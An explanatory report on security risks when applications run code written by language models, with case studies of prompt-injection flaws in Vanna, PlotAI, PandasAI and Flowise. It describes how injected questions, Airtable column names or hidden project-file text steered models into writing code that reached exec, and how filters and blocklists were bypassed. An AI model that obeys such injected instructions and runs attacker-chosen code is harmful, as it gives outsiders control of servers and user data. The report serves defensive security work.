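# Security risk in auxiliary features that run code written by language models

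## How a language model's text comes to be run as code

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text, piece by piece, by predicting what is likely to come next. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch et al., 2025), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, lists tables and program code among the forms this output can take.

Many applications pass a language model's text to another program, which acts on it. A database runs it as a query, a Python interpreter runs it as a program, and a browser renders it as a web page. An outsider who can influence what the model writes then has some influence over what those programs do, whereas text that people only read can often do no worse than mislead them. Several of the serious published vulnerabilities of this kind were in auxiliary features, such as charts, previews and logs, rather than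 in the capability people had chosen the product for.

### A sales assistant

Suppose a company wants its managers to get at sales figures without learning SQL, the language in which programs query databases. It builds an assistant. A manager types a question, say, which region sold the most last quarter, and then:

1. The program puts the question into a prompt (the text it sends to the model) along with a description of the database tables, and the model writes an SQL query.
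2. The program runs the query and gets back a table of results.
3. The program sends a second prompt, containing the question, the query and the names and types of the result columns, and the model writes Python code for a chart.
4. The program runs that code.
5. The model words a short answer from the results, and the program displays it beside the chart in the manager's browser.
6. The program saves the exchange to a log, from which it can rebuild the conversation later.

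The first four steps copy the design of Vanna.AI, an open-source library. *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024), by the software security company JFrog, describes a serious flaw in the library's charting step.

### What exec and eval do

Python has two built-in functions that run a string of characters as code. `eval` evaluates a single expression, such as 3 * 7, and returns its value. `exec` runs any number of statements, so the code in the string can load libraries, define functions and open files. Drawing a chart takes several statements, so step 4 needs `exec`.

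By default, according to Python's *Built-in functions*, code run this way executes in the current scope, so it can see and change the variables of the program around it. An operating system also grants permissions to a running program as a whole, so code that arrived as a string has the same permissions as the rest of the program. OpenMV's *Dynamic code*, from the manual of a small programmable camera, warns that the input can do anything the calling script could do, including deleting every file on the device. In the sales assistant, the chart code gets access to a database password, a key for the paid model service and probably a network connection to other company machines, though it needs none of them.

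Python lets a program give `exec` a shortened list of the functions the code may use, but the documentation says this is "not a security mechanism", because the code can still reach every built-in function. A dependable limit has to come from outside the interpreter, in the form of a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what the running code can reach.

After reading a blog post on code injection caused by generative AI, DanielRuf (2024) complained on GitHub that Python's documentation had no warning about unsafe use of the two functions. Both entries now say that calling the function with "untrusted user-supplied input" will lead to security vulnerabilities. A hurried developer could still think the warning doesn't cover the chart code, because that code seems to come from the model rather than the user.

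### Sinks and trust boundaries

Security engineers look for such problems by following data from where it enters a program to where it takes effect. MITRE's *CWE-94*, an entry in a public catalogue of programming weaknesses, uses the standard terms "source" for an origin of input and "sink" for a destination where the data reaches an external component or a lower layer such as the operating system. In the sales assistant, the question box is an obvious source, and the model's text has four sinks: the database, `exec`, the web page and whatever reads the log back in.

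A trust boundary is a line in a system where developers have to treat any data that crosses it as possibly hostile. Most developers would draw one around the question box. It is less obvious whether they should draw another around the model, since the company chose the model, pays for it and wrote its instructions.

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) argues that the model usually carries an attacker's influence to a sink that was already dangerous, rather than creating the vulnerability itself. The harm occurs when the component at that sink treats the model's text as trusted. The paper covers classic web attacks and excludes generated program code, but its reasoning carries over fairly easily to step 4, because `exec` was dangerous long before anyone connected a model to it.

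Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a test application, TicketOracle, and used it to test seven models in five scenarios, all aimed at making the server send web requests it should not send. Susceptibility varied substantially between models. A company can therefore lower the odds of a successful attack by switching to a less susceptible model, but the unsafe sink remains.

### Prompt injection

An outsider would usually influence the chart code through prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker either types the text into the application (direct injection) or hides it in material that the model will read later (indirect injection), in which case they may never use the application. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruiting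 software that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the CV for interview, and the model treats it as an instruction.

In the sales assistant, anyone with a login can attempt direct injection. Customers can attempt indirect injection if the order form has a notes field, because the notes are stored in the database and step 5 shows query results to the model. As designed, step 3 passes along only column names and types, so a customer's note cannot directly reach the chart prompt. It could if a developer later added sample rows to that prompt to improve the charts.

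JFrog advises developers not to rely on pre-prompting, the natural defence of instructing the model to write only chart code and disregard any other request. The developer's instructions and the user's words reach the model as the same kind of input, with no separate channel for control. David C explains that a model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far, without an internal distinction between "data" and "instruction".

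Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a web form and a careless program pastes it into a query. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because the program sends the query and the values separately, so the database engine cannot interpret a value as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. Developers can train a model to rank their instructions above other text, mark off the untrusted parts of a prompt, or run a detector over the input, and some of these measures make attacks harder. Lists of forbidden phrases help less, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges manipulates into acting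 for them. If so, the limits on what the model can do belong in ordinary, deterministic code around it.

MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the catalogue's entry for prompt injection, is more optimistic. It rates the sanitisation of user input (checking it and removing dangerous parts) as highly effective, and one of its worked examples treats a few extra lines in the developer's standing instructions as a significant mitigation. That is hard to reconcile with David C's argument. The same example also includes a caveat that removes much of the reassurance, because model output varies from run to run and nobody can confirm that the bad behaviour has gone without thorough testing and continuous monitoring. The entry's other worked example is more convincing. The application expects two catalogue numbers and rejects input in any other format before building the prompt. This works because the input has a narrow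 format, whereas a sales question is free text and has no fixed format to check.

### Isolated and integrated injection

The harm a successful injection can do depends on what the model's text can reach. JFrog distinguishes isolated from integrated prompt injection. In the isolated kind, the model is not connected to anything that acts, so the damage is limited to the generated text. In the integrated kind, the model is directly linked to command execution or decision-making. These labels describe the application more than the attack, since the same injected sentence could produce an embarrassing paragraph in one product and a running program in another.

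The far end of that range is remote code execution (RCE), in which an outsider makes a machine run code they chose. RCE can lead to most other harms, such as reading files, copying passwords and moving on to neighbouring machines. In the sales assistant, an attacker who steers the query in step 1 can reach whatever the assistant's database account can read or change, which may be serious in itself, but one who steers the chart code in step 3 can do anything the host program can do.

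The distinction is less clear at step 5, when the answer appears on a web page. Browsers interpret some text as markup and script, so whether an injection there stays isolated depends on how the developer built the page.

### How to read a vulnerability record

A flaw in a published product usually gets a number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. GCVE's *CWE 1427* listing includes a typical record, CVE-2024-3303. Its title gives the weakness and the product, GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code. A short summary states that an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, and lists the affected versions. The record also includes the weakness class, a field for the organisation that assigned the number, and links to the original reports. The year in a CVE number can differ from the year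 the record was published, which in this case was February 2025.

Many records also include a severity score between 0 and 10 from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists the current bands as low (0.1 to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) and critical (9.0 to 10.0). The score is calculated from the answers to fixed questions about whether the attack can arrive over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, whether a user has to do something first, and how badly the attack would hurt confidentiality, integrity and availability. The vector string, a line of abbreviations beside the score, records these answers and is often more informative than the number.

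NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The base score rates how severe a flaw is in itself, and leaves out how many people use the feature and whether anyone is attacking it. The database's analysts also assume the worst where information is missing, so a flaw gets a 10.0 if the vendor discloses no details.

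Scores from that database are also becoming less complete. NIST, the US standards agency that runs it, once aimed to analyse every CVE. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the agency now adds scores and product lists only to records that meet set criteria. eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* reports that since 15 April 2026 the agency has prioritised flaws that are already under attack, affect federal systems, or are in software that a US executive order classes as critical. A bug in the charting code of a small open-source library may well meet none of these criteria.

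A CVE number identifies a particular flaw, and a CWE number (from MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration) identifies the type of mistake that caused it. Three types matter most for the sales assistant.

CWE-94, code injection, covers programs that build code from input an outsider can influence, without neutralising the parts that change what the code does. Step 4 is a clear example, and MITRE now lists LLM products that passed such code to `exec` among its real-world examples. MITRE first recommends redesigning the program so that it need not generate code. Its second recommendation is a sandbox, but it warns that this protects the operating system and may leave the rest of the application exposed.

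CWE-79, cross-site scripting, concerns step 5. It occurs when a program places text in a web page without neutralising it, and the reader's browser runs any script the text contains. The script has the same access as the site's own scripts, so it may be able to read the cookies that keep the reader logged in. According to MITRE's *CWE-79*, the most effective fix is to encode the output properly, which converts characters such as "<" into a form that the browser displays rather than interprets.

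CWE-502, unsafe deserialisation, could occur in step 6. Serialising an object packages it for storage, and deserialising it rebuilds it. In some formats, including Python's pickle, the stored data can specify actions for the program to carry out during rebuilding, so a tampered file can run unwanted code as it loads. OpenSSF's *CWE-502* guide illustrates this danger for Python programmers. A plain-text log wouldn't have this particular problem. MITRE's *CWE-502* lists the weakness as often prevalent in AI and machine-learning products.

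None of these three definitions is specific to language models. The catalogue has since gained classes specific to generative AI, including CWE-1427, which covers how a program builds its prompts, and CWE-1426, which MITRE applies to products that fail to validate what the model generates. One flaw can involve several classes, which makes counting difficult. For example, an attack on the chart step starts as CWE-1427 and ends as CWE-94. The *Common Weakness Enumeration* pages from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, list 29 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427, the latest from November 2026. That is very likely an undercount of prompt injection flaws, because a flaw filed only under CWE-94 would not appear there, and MITRE advises that indirect injection may belong in a different class.

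## What counts as an auxiliary feature, and when execution is silent

A CVE record lists a product and a type of flaw, but not whether people chose the product for the feature that contained the flaw. Anyone claiming that risk is concentrated in auxiliary features first has to decide which features are auxiliary, preferably without looking at where the flaws were found. Otherwise, it is tempting to call any feature auxiliary once it has proved vulnerable.

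A headline feature is the capability people choose a product for and its makers document and test. The sales assistant's headline feature is turning a manager's question into a database query. An auxiliary feature is a convenience built around the headline feature, such as charting, formatting, parsing, previewing or logging.

### Three tests for an auxiliary feature

1. Removal: would the product keep its purpose without the feature?
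2. Default: is the feature on unless someone turns it off?
3. Documentation: do the makers present the feature as a capability or as a convenience?

The removal test has a precedent. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) sorted 133 software packages partly by whether each would lose its core purpose without its language-model support, and classed 84 as packages that would. The same question works for a single feature. Vanna's charts are clearly removable, since Vanna told users whose notebooks had stalled to try switching charts off, and those users would still get their query and table of results.

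NVD's *CVE-2024-5565* (2024), the official record of the Vanna flaw, notes that charting was on by default. Posit's *Visualizations* describes the opposite arrangement in querychat, another tool for questioning data in plain language. A developer has to install an extra package and add "visualize" to a list of tools before querychat shows any charts. The default suggests whether anybody chose the feature, since a developer who adds charts to querychat has at least had occasion to think about them. But being on by default can't make a feature auxiliary, because headline features are usually on by default too.

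The documentation test is the least clear of the three. Vanna's older documentation calls the library's `ask` function a "convenience wrapper", but the function generates and runs the SQL as well as the chart code, so the label applies to the whole bundle and not to charts in particular. For version 2.0, a complete rewrite, Vanna listed charts under "What You Get", next to the SQL, the data table and a written summary. A reader who relied on documentation alone might therefore classify the same feature differently depending on the version.

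When the tests give different results, the removal test should take precedence. If that test has no clear result, documentation can settle the classification, but only if it covers the version that had the flaw. The default setting doesn't change the label, but it affects how many installations are exposed. By this rule, charts are auxiliary in both versions of Vanna.

### Two questions about silence

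Execution is silent when a program runs or interprets model output that the user neither asked for nor saw first. If the user requested the step, or the program showed the output before acting on it, the execution is open, though it may still be dangerous.

For Vanna's default chart, the answer to both questions is no. In the documentation's example, a user asked for the top ten artists by sales, and the `ask` function returned the SQL query, the table, the finished chart and some follow-up questions, but not the chart code. The user might therefore not see that code even after it ran. Vanna's *vn.ask* advised developers working outside notebooks (documents in which programmers run code piece by piece) to call the underlying functions separately. A developer who did so could have added a check between generating the chart code and running it. Vanna's stated reason for the advice was the delay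 users would experience, not security.

A code interpreter, a product that people use to have a model write and run code, is usually more open. Open Interpreter, which runs the code on the user's own computer, asks for confirmation first unless the user has turned this off. According to OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT writes and runs Python for some data-analysis tasks, and users should review the code before relying on the result. This review comes after the code has run, but the execution still counts as open because the user asked for the analysis and OpenAI documents running code as a way of producing it.

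The headline features so far run openly and the auxiliary one silently, but either kind of feature can run openly or silently. A querychat user who asks for survival rates "as a bar chart" has requested the chart, so the auxiliary charting feature runs openly. The same feature runs silently when it draws a chart that nobody requested, for a question that would merely benefit from one. Silence is therefore a property of a particular run, and the same feature can have both silent and open runs.

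Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows how a headline feature can run silently. In manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, the default for interactive terminal sessions, a second model reviews the actions instead. Most of the commands serve a task the user requested. But if hidden text in a project file leads the agent to run an unrelated command, and the reviewing model lets it through, the command runs without anyone having requested it or seen it first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode nevertheless caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in the company's testing. Showing people the output first is therefore not necessarily the stronger safeguard, perhaps because people tire of approving things.

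What counts as a request is partly a matter of judgement. A manager who asks for a chart probably doesn't know that this means running Python. If a request had to include that knowledge, nearly all execution would be silent for people who don't program. A more workable rule is that users have requested a step if they asked for its result. This rule is harder to apply to web pages. The manager wants the answer on the screen, but hardly asked the browser to run a script inside it or fetch an image from somewhere else. It seems fair to treat displaying the words as requested, but not running the script or fetching the image.

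Both questions also assume an honest user. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and would approve the harmful code they asked for, so a confirmation box helps only if the person clicking it would lose something when the code runs.

CVSS has a similar measure, but it covers what someone other than the attacker has to do for an attack to succeed, not whether execution is silent. CERT/CC's *User Interaction* lists the measure's values in version 4 as None, Passive and Active. An attack would score None even if the attacker typed the injection into a chat box and read every line of the resulting code.

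### Flaws that need a language model

A feature can be auxiliary, and run silently, without a language model having anything to do with its flaws. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, supply the missing distinction. Their formal definition of an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability is a software vulnerability "triggered by the action of LLMs". Their introduction has a stricter wording, in which exploitation "must involve an LLM". The strict wording is easier to apply, because one can imagine the model gone and ask whether an attacker could still exploit the flaw. They describe three routes by which a model can take part:

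- Through generated artefacts, where the model writes code, an expression, a database query or a shell command, and this reaches a component that runs it. The sales assistant's chart code takes this route. Ma and colleagues' example is a flaw in a LangChain component for answering maths questions (LangChain is a framework for building applications on language models).
- Through model-mediated actions, where the attack depends on the model choosing a tool, filling in the tool's arguments or triggering a privileged operation. The sales assistant has no such route, because its steps run in a fixed order. It would gain one if the model could decide to email the chart to somebody.
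- Through consumption of output, where a program displays, parses or passes on the model's text in an unsafe way. The web page and the log in the sales assistant both belong here.

The routes overlap a little. Ma and colleagues classify a flaw in vLLM, an open-source program for running models on a server, under consumption of output. But the faulty code passed part of the model's text to Python's `eval`, which looks very much like running a generated expression. The difference seems to be what the developers intended, since a charting feature is supposed to run the model's text and a parser is only supposed to read it.

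Ma and colleagues contrast this with LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities, which occur in software that uses language models but don't depend on anything a model does. One of their examples is CVE-2024-11394 in Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library for loading and running models. It is an ordinary unsafe deserialisation flaw, in which an attacker's code runs while the library loads a malicious model file, before the model produces any output. Other flaws in this group let an attacker write files to the wrong place through a normal web request, or tie up a server with text that is slow to process.

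An ecosystem flaw can be as severe as one with a model in the loop, but it calls for different defences. Neither checking the model's output nor switching to a model that resists prompt injection would protect against a malicious model file. Likewise, scanning every downloaded model file would not stop an application from running whatever chart code the model writes.

### Three hard cases

PandasAI is a data-analysis library that answers questions by running Python code from a language model. PandasAI's *Code Execution and Sandbox Environment* says so in its opening sentence and warns that malicious users might manipulate the model into writing harmful code. Running generated code is a headline feature of PandasAI because little of the product would be left without it. Vanna's charting step does much the same thing technically, but it is auxiliary. The label describes the code's role in the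 product, not how dangerous it is. PandasAI's sandbox, which developers have to install and enable separately, doesn't affect the label either.

vLLM's tool-call parser is harder to place. When a model decides to use a tool, such as a weather service, it writes the request as text, and the parser turns that text into a structured call. Few users will ever notice it. vLLM's *Tool Calling* explains that automatic tool calling works only if the operator switches it on and selects a parser. The server has other ways to produce a call when the developer has named the tool in advance or made a call compulsory. So the parser is off by default, and yet the feature that lets a model choose its own tools can't work without it.

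The result of the removal test here depends on which product is being assessed. Without the parser, vLLM would still serve text, but an agent built on vLLM might be useless. The test should be applied to the product named in the vulnerability record, so that readers can't choose whichever result suits them. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, names vLLM, which makes the parser auxiliary. Someone assessing the agent could reasonably call the parser an essential part of its headline feature, and should say which product they mean. Whether the execution is silent is easier to judge. A user may well have asked for a tool call, but not for the server to evaluate its arguments as Python, and nobody sees the arguments before the server evaluates them.

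LangChain's log streaming is hard to classify for a different reason. The method `astream_log` reports what an application is doing as it runs, and its code is in `langchain-core`, the framework's central package. That location is poor evidence of what people choose the framework for. The removal test is hardly hypothetical here, because OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026) announces that LangChain will deprecate the method along with two other older interfaces, and directs developers to newer ones. Log streaming is therefore auxiliary. The serialisation code underneath is less clearly auxiliary, because message history, caches and document stores use it too.

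It is also unclear whether LangChain's flaws involve a model. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026) describes a serialisation flaw that let ordinary data pass for one of the framework's own objects. The most common route is through fields of a model's response, which an attacker can influence by prompt injection, but plain user data, such as metadata, can carry the same structure with no model involved. The flaw fits the looser wording from Ma and colleagues but not the strict one. The later advisory, on the deprecated interfaces, concerns untrusted structured input that an application accepts and passes along. This flaw needs no model output, so it falls on the ecosystem side even though it affects the same log-streaming method. For a mixed case like the earlier flaw, labelling each route of attack is more accurate than giving the whole CVE one label.

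Researchers have to do all of this sorting by reading. Shifat and colleagues found that GitHub's security advisories record the affected package, the severity and the type of weakness, but have no structured field for whether a model was involved. Five security researchers labelled the attacks in Ma and colleagues' dataset. They each traced the attacks from the attacker's entry point to the vulnerable operation, labelled them independently and then discussed their disagreements. They left a flaw out of the LLM-in-the-loop group if the evidence was insufficient, so that group is probably somewhat too small. Ma and colleagues don't report how often the researchers agreed before discussion.

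Shifat and colleagues report a measure of agreement for a related task. Two of them assigned 100 advisories to risk categories from OWASP, a software security foundation, and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Readers sorting features into headline and auxiliary, or runs into open and silent, would probably agree less, since they also have to judge what a product is for and what its user meant to ask.

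## Charts and data analysis: running generated code inside the application

JFrog's researchers first looked at Vanna because it connected a language model to a database, which they expected to lead to a disastrous SQL injection. They report that they were surprised to find the vulnerability in a different feature, the one that draws query results as charts. PlotAI, PandasAI and Flowise have also had serious flaws with the same basic design, in which an application runs Python that a model has just written. The four projects responded differently, so the cases also give some evidence about which remedies work.

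### How a question reached exec in Vanna

Vanna's `ask` function follows the first four steps of the sales assistant, from question to query to chart code to `exec`. It takes the last two steps only if the `visualize` setting is true, which was the default. The model then gets a second prompt for Python code that uses the charting library Plotly.

The user's words enter the second prompt twice, as the question itself and through the query the model wrote in response. The database made an attack slightly harder, because Vanna reached the charting step only after a query had run. JFrog's first, crude injection made the model output laughter instead of SQL, and the database returned a syntax error, which stopped the attack. A more careful injection reached the charting step, and the chart code listed the files in the program's current directory.

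Vanna gave the chart code the two things it needed, the table of results and the Plotly library. It also passed in `globals()`, which holds everything the surrounding module has defined or imported. `exec` would have been unsafe even without `globals()`, but including it suggests that the developers were thinking about what a chart needs rather than what hostile code could do.

Vanna AI's *Hardening Guide* describes five function calls in the built-in web app: generate the SQL, check whether it should run, run it, generate the chart code, and run the chart code. Developers can replace the SQL check with a stricter one, but the sequence has no equivalent check for the chart code. In JFrog's listing, the chart code does pass through a function with "sanitize" in its name, but that function didn't stop the attack. It looks very much as if the team protected the main feature, SQL generation,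 and overlooked the risk in charting, though this is only one team.

### Two records and a hardening guide

JFrog's record, CVE-2024-5565, appeared on 31 May 2024. Tong Liu found the flaw independently and reported it through Huntr, a bug bounty platform, which led to a second record, CVE-2024-5826, on 27 June. The first record has a severity score of 8.1. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-5826* (2024) lists a score of 9.8 for the second, along with the vector used to calculate it. Changing attack complexity from low to high in that vector lowers the score to exactly 8.1, so the two assessors probably disagreed only about how hard it is to get a model to write the wrong code. Either rating is defensible, because an injection may take several attempts but each one takes almost no effort.

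The records also give different causes for the flaw. NVD's *CVE-2024-5565 Detail* (2024) attributes it to outside input reaching `ask` while charts are on, while Liu's record gives the root cause as the lack of a sandbox. A developer who read only the NVD record might turn charts off or block untrusted users, while one who read Liu's would isolate the code. Liu's record was late to appear in Python's advisory database. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-562* (2026) has a publication date of 29 June 2026, two years after the flaw became public.

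Vanna's maintainer answered JFrog's disclosure with the hardening guide. According to the guide, the default settings are meant to get a "personal copilot" or a prototype running quickly. Developers who open Vanna to other people should add a login, since the starter interfaces lack one. They should also give Vanna a database account with limited permissions and run the chart code in a sandbox. Alternatively, they can override the function that generates the chart code so that it returns an empty string. Vanna then draws a standard chart by fixed rules.

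The default is reasonable for one person asking their own questions on their own laptop, because nobody else supplies any of the text. On a shared server, safety depended on each developer finding the guide and acting on it. The last piece of advice implies that developers needed only a small override to have Vanna draw charts without any generated code.

### The old code in Vanna 2.0

The rewritten Vanna 2.0 package still contained the old library, in a folder named "legacy". On 6 March 2026 a user of VulDB, a vulnerability database open to public submissions, reported that generated chart code could still reach `exec` there. VulDB's moderators accepted the submission two weeks later (VulDB, *vanna.ai vanna 2.0.2 Remote command execution*, 2026), and it became CVE-2026-4511. According to GCVE (2026), the flaw affects versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2, and the vendor did not respond to an early warning.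 The mechanism is the same as in 2024, and the rewrite did not remove it.

It is less clear how many installations this endangers. Vanna AI's *Migration Guide* describes an adapter for developers who can't move to the new design immediately. The adapter wraps their existing Vanna object and gives the new agent its function for running SQL, along with some tools for searching and saving past questions, but the guide doesn't list charting among them. A site that relies on the adapter alone may never reach the old `exec`, but one that still calls the old functions directly probably would. VulDB's description of what could happen is also conditional on `exec` running the code.

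The severity scores are surprisingly low. VulDB gave the flaw 6.3 under version 3.1 of the scoring system and 5.3 under version 4, and the National Vulnerability Database's copy of the record shows 2.1 under version 4. VulDB assumed that the attacker needs an account, which is fair for many installations. It also rated the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, which is hard to defend for a flaw that lets an outsider run arbitrary commands on the server. Liu's record lists all three as high. Essentially the same mistake in the same product has therefore received scores from 2.1 to 9.8, and a team that patches in order of score would treat the two records very differently.

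A fix now seems unlikely. The owner archived Vanna's public code repository on 29 March 2026, eight days after the record came out, and it has been read-only since.

### PlotAI's disabled line

PlotAI, from the company MLJAR, draws charts from plain-language requests. Charting is its main feature, whereas Vanna used the same technique for a convenience feature. *CVE-2025-1497* (2025), from Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, attributes the flaw to a lack of validation of the model's output, which lets an attacker run arbitrary Python. All versions up to 0.0.6 are affected. *CVE-2025-1497* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists CVSS severity scores of 9.8 under version 3 and 9.3 under version 4.

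The vendor turned the vulnerable line into a comment, which Python skips. Anyone who wants to keep using the software has to restore the line and accept the risk. CERT Polska adds that the vendor does not plan to release a patch.

This is blunt but has some merit. Nobody will now run PlotAI's generated code by accident, and a developer who restores the line has at least seen it. But the restored program has the original flaw in full, and someone can accept the risk without understanding it, particularly if they only want a chart and find a forum post explaining which line to edit. MLJAR's reluctance to patch is easier to understand given that the product exists to run generated chart code. The realistic choices were to isolate the code or to stop generating it, and either would have been a substantial redesign.

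### PandasAI and its filters

PandasAI's main feature also runs generated code, but its developers had tried to make that code safe before it ran. CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) mentions limits on which modules the code could import, protections against jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its rules), and lists of what was allowed. NVIDIA's AI red team, a group that attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, got past these defenses during a routine review of an internal analytics tool built on the library.

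NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* dates the first public report of the issue, by an outside researcher, to 29 April 2023, well before that review. NVIDIA reported further problems on 27 June 2024 to the maintainers, who released the first mitigations within three weeks. In October NVIDIA brought in the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and vendors handle disclosures. On 20 November PandasAI confirmed that its changes dealt with the original demonstration, but five days later NVIDIA sent a new demonstration that got past them. The vulnerability record, CVE-2024-12366, followed on 11 February 2025, more than 21 months after the first public report.

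The delay might just reflect a small project with limited time, and NVIDIA thanks the maintainers for being responsive. The five days in November are more revealing, because the maintainers had fixed the attack they had seen and the people who devised it quickly found another. NVIDIA says the collaboration then shifted from patching particular bypasses to structural protection.

PandasAI added three security settings (standard, advanced and none), a checker that uses a language model, and an optional sandbox. According to a later user report, VulDB's *Sinaptik AI PandasAI >= 3.0.0 Code Injection (CWE-94)*, the developers removed the old checks on the code's structure in version 3 as they moved towards the sandbox, but never made the sandbox the default. If the report is right, version 3's default settings give users less protection than version 2 did. The claim comes from a single submission,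 but it is consistent with PandasAI's instructions, under which developers install and enable the sandbox separately.

### Flowise's instructions and blocklists

Flowise is an open-source tool for building chatbots and agents by arranging boxes called nodes. Two of these nodes, the CSV Agent and the Airtable Agent, answer questions about data in CSV files and in tables on Airtable, an online database service. Both are auxiliary by the removal test because Flowise would still serve its purpose without them, although someone whose whole chatbot consists of one such node would consider it essential.

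The Airtable Agent fetches the table, extracts the column names and types, and puts them into a prompt with the user's question. The model writes Python for pandas, a data-analysis library, and the Flowise server runs it. The agent then uses a second prompt to turn the result into a sentence. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41138* (2026) describes the first flaw, which was that nothing checked the text on its way from the question to the code.

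Flowise's developers then added two protections, which OSV's *Flowise* describes as of version 3.0.13. They added a security paragraph to the prompt that restricted the model to operations on the table, ruled out imports and file access, and warned that the application would reject anything else. The application also checked the finished code against a list of forbidden patterns and refused to run it if it found a match. Users whose questions triggered the filter were told to try rephrasing them "to use only pandas DataFrame operations", which can't have meant much to those who didn't program.

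Researchers working with the Zero Day Initiative, Trend Micro's programme for coordinating vulnerability reports, got past both. Their report reached Flowise on 26 February 2026, according to the programme's *FlowiseAI Flowise Airtable_Agent Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), seven weeks before GitLab's page on the first flaw appeared. They tested with Llama 3.2, a fairly small model from Meta, and noted that an attack might take several attempts or a different technique with another model. A stronger model might have obeyed the security paragraph more often, but the attacker needed no account and could keep trying.

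Some attacks don't go through the question box. Column names go into the prompt, so anyone who controls the Airtable table can plant an indirect prompt injection in them. A logged-in user who can edit the chatbot can also connect it to their own server, which returns code in place of a model's reply. Instructions in the prompt can't stop this second attack because no model receives them.

Flowise responded by banning imports altogether in version 3.1.0, but the blocklist failed again. VulnCheck's *Flowise before 3.1.3 Remote Code Execution via Airtable Agent* gives the later flaw a score of 9.0. The CSV Agent had a similar history. The Zero Day Initiative's *FlowiseAI Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) covers a flaw that researchers reported in February and the programme published in June. One of the same researchers reported a second flaw, CVE-2026-70477,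 on 23 April, and the Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) followed on 9 September. BugsToday's *Flowise Turns Prompt Injection Into RCE. The CSV Agent Is the Weapon* (2026) reports a score of 9.8 for this second flaw and a fix in version 3.1.3.

Both CSV advisories attribute the flaw to insufficient sanitisation of untrusted data that goes into the prompt. That wording could mislead developers into trying to sanitise the users' free-text questions, which nobody knows how to do. The Airtable advisory more usefully cites the lack of proper sandboxing when the server runs the generated script.

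Another CSV Agent flaw, CVE-2026-69264, did not involve model output. The node had one validator for the model's code and another for custom instructions on reading the file. It also built a short set-up script from the file setting. GitLab reports that neither validator checked this script, so even perfect validators would not have protected it. A user with permission to edit chatbots could put harmful text in the file setting, and any visitor's request would then trigger it.

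### Why filters keep failing

NVIDIA's team holds that sanitisation cannot be the main barrier. A filter's author has to decide in advance which code to refuse, but the model writes new code for every request. Someone influencing that code may be looking for anything the filter misses, and needs to find only one omission.

Python makes static filtering harder than it might be in a more limited language, because the filter reads the code before it runs and much of what Python code does is determined only at run time. The permitted libraries are also a problem. Data analysis needs a library like pandas, and large libraries contain functions that do much more than arithmetic on tables. NVIDIA lists the use of trusted library functions among the ways attackers defeat sanitisation. The Flowise advisory cites CWE-184, the class in MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses for incomplete lists of forbidden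 input.

PandasAI and Flowise may have failed because their filters were poor. A list of what is permitted ought to be stronger than a list of what is forbidden, because it blocks anything its author failed to foresee. However, PandasAI used lists of permitted items too, and NVIDIA got past them. A stricter list could presumably hold, but it would have to exclude so much of Python that writing the remaining code would be like filling in a small form. It would then be simpler to have the model fill in an actual form instead of writing code.

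NVIDIA does not recommend abandoning filters. They stop opportunistic attacks, and a developer can add one with little effort to a system that already has a stronger barrier. The danger is that a filter seems to work, because it blocks every attack its developers thought of and therefore passes their tests.

A second model that inspects the code is not limited to a fixed list of patterns. PandasAI's *Introduction to the Advanced Security Agent* describes such a checker, in beta, which tries to identify queries that could generate malicious code. NVIDIA considers such checks an extra layer of protection that can still be bypassed. An attacker's text can influence the checker as well as the model it supervises, and the attacker can try again after each refusal.

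Anthropic's results with the reviewing model in Claude Code are more encouraging, but they come from a different product and compare the model with human reviewers, which is a weak standard for a server open to strangers. They suggest that a checker is worth having where the alternative is a confirmation box. When an application draws a chart without asking the user, the alternatives include not running the code at all.

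### What a sandbox costs

A sandbox limits what any code can reach, so it doesn't have to detect harmful code. NVIDIA calls sandboxing the only reliable boundary and recommends isolating each execution so that an attack affects only one session or user.

PandasAI offers a sandbox that runs generated code in a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own file system. The container has no network connection and limits the memory and processing power the code can use. If Vanna had used such a sandbox, the chart code in the attack would have listed only the files of a nearly empty container and could not have sent anything out.

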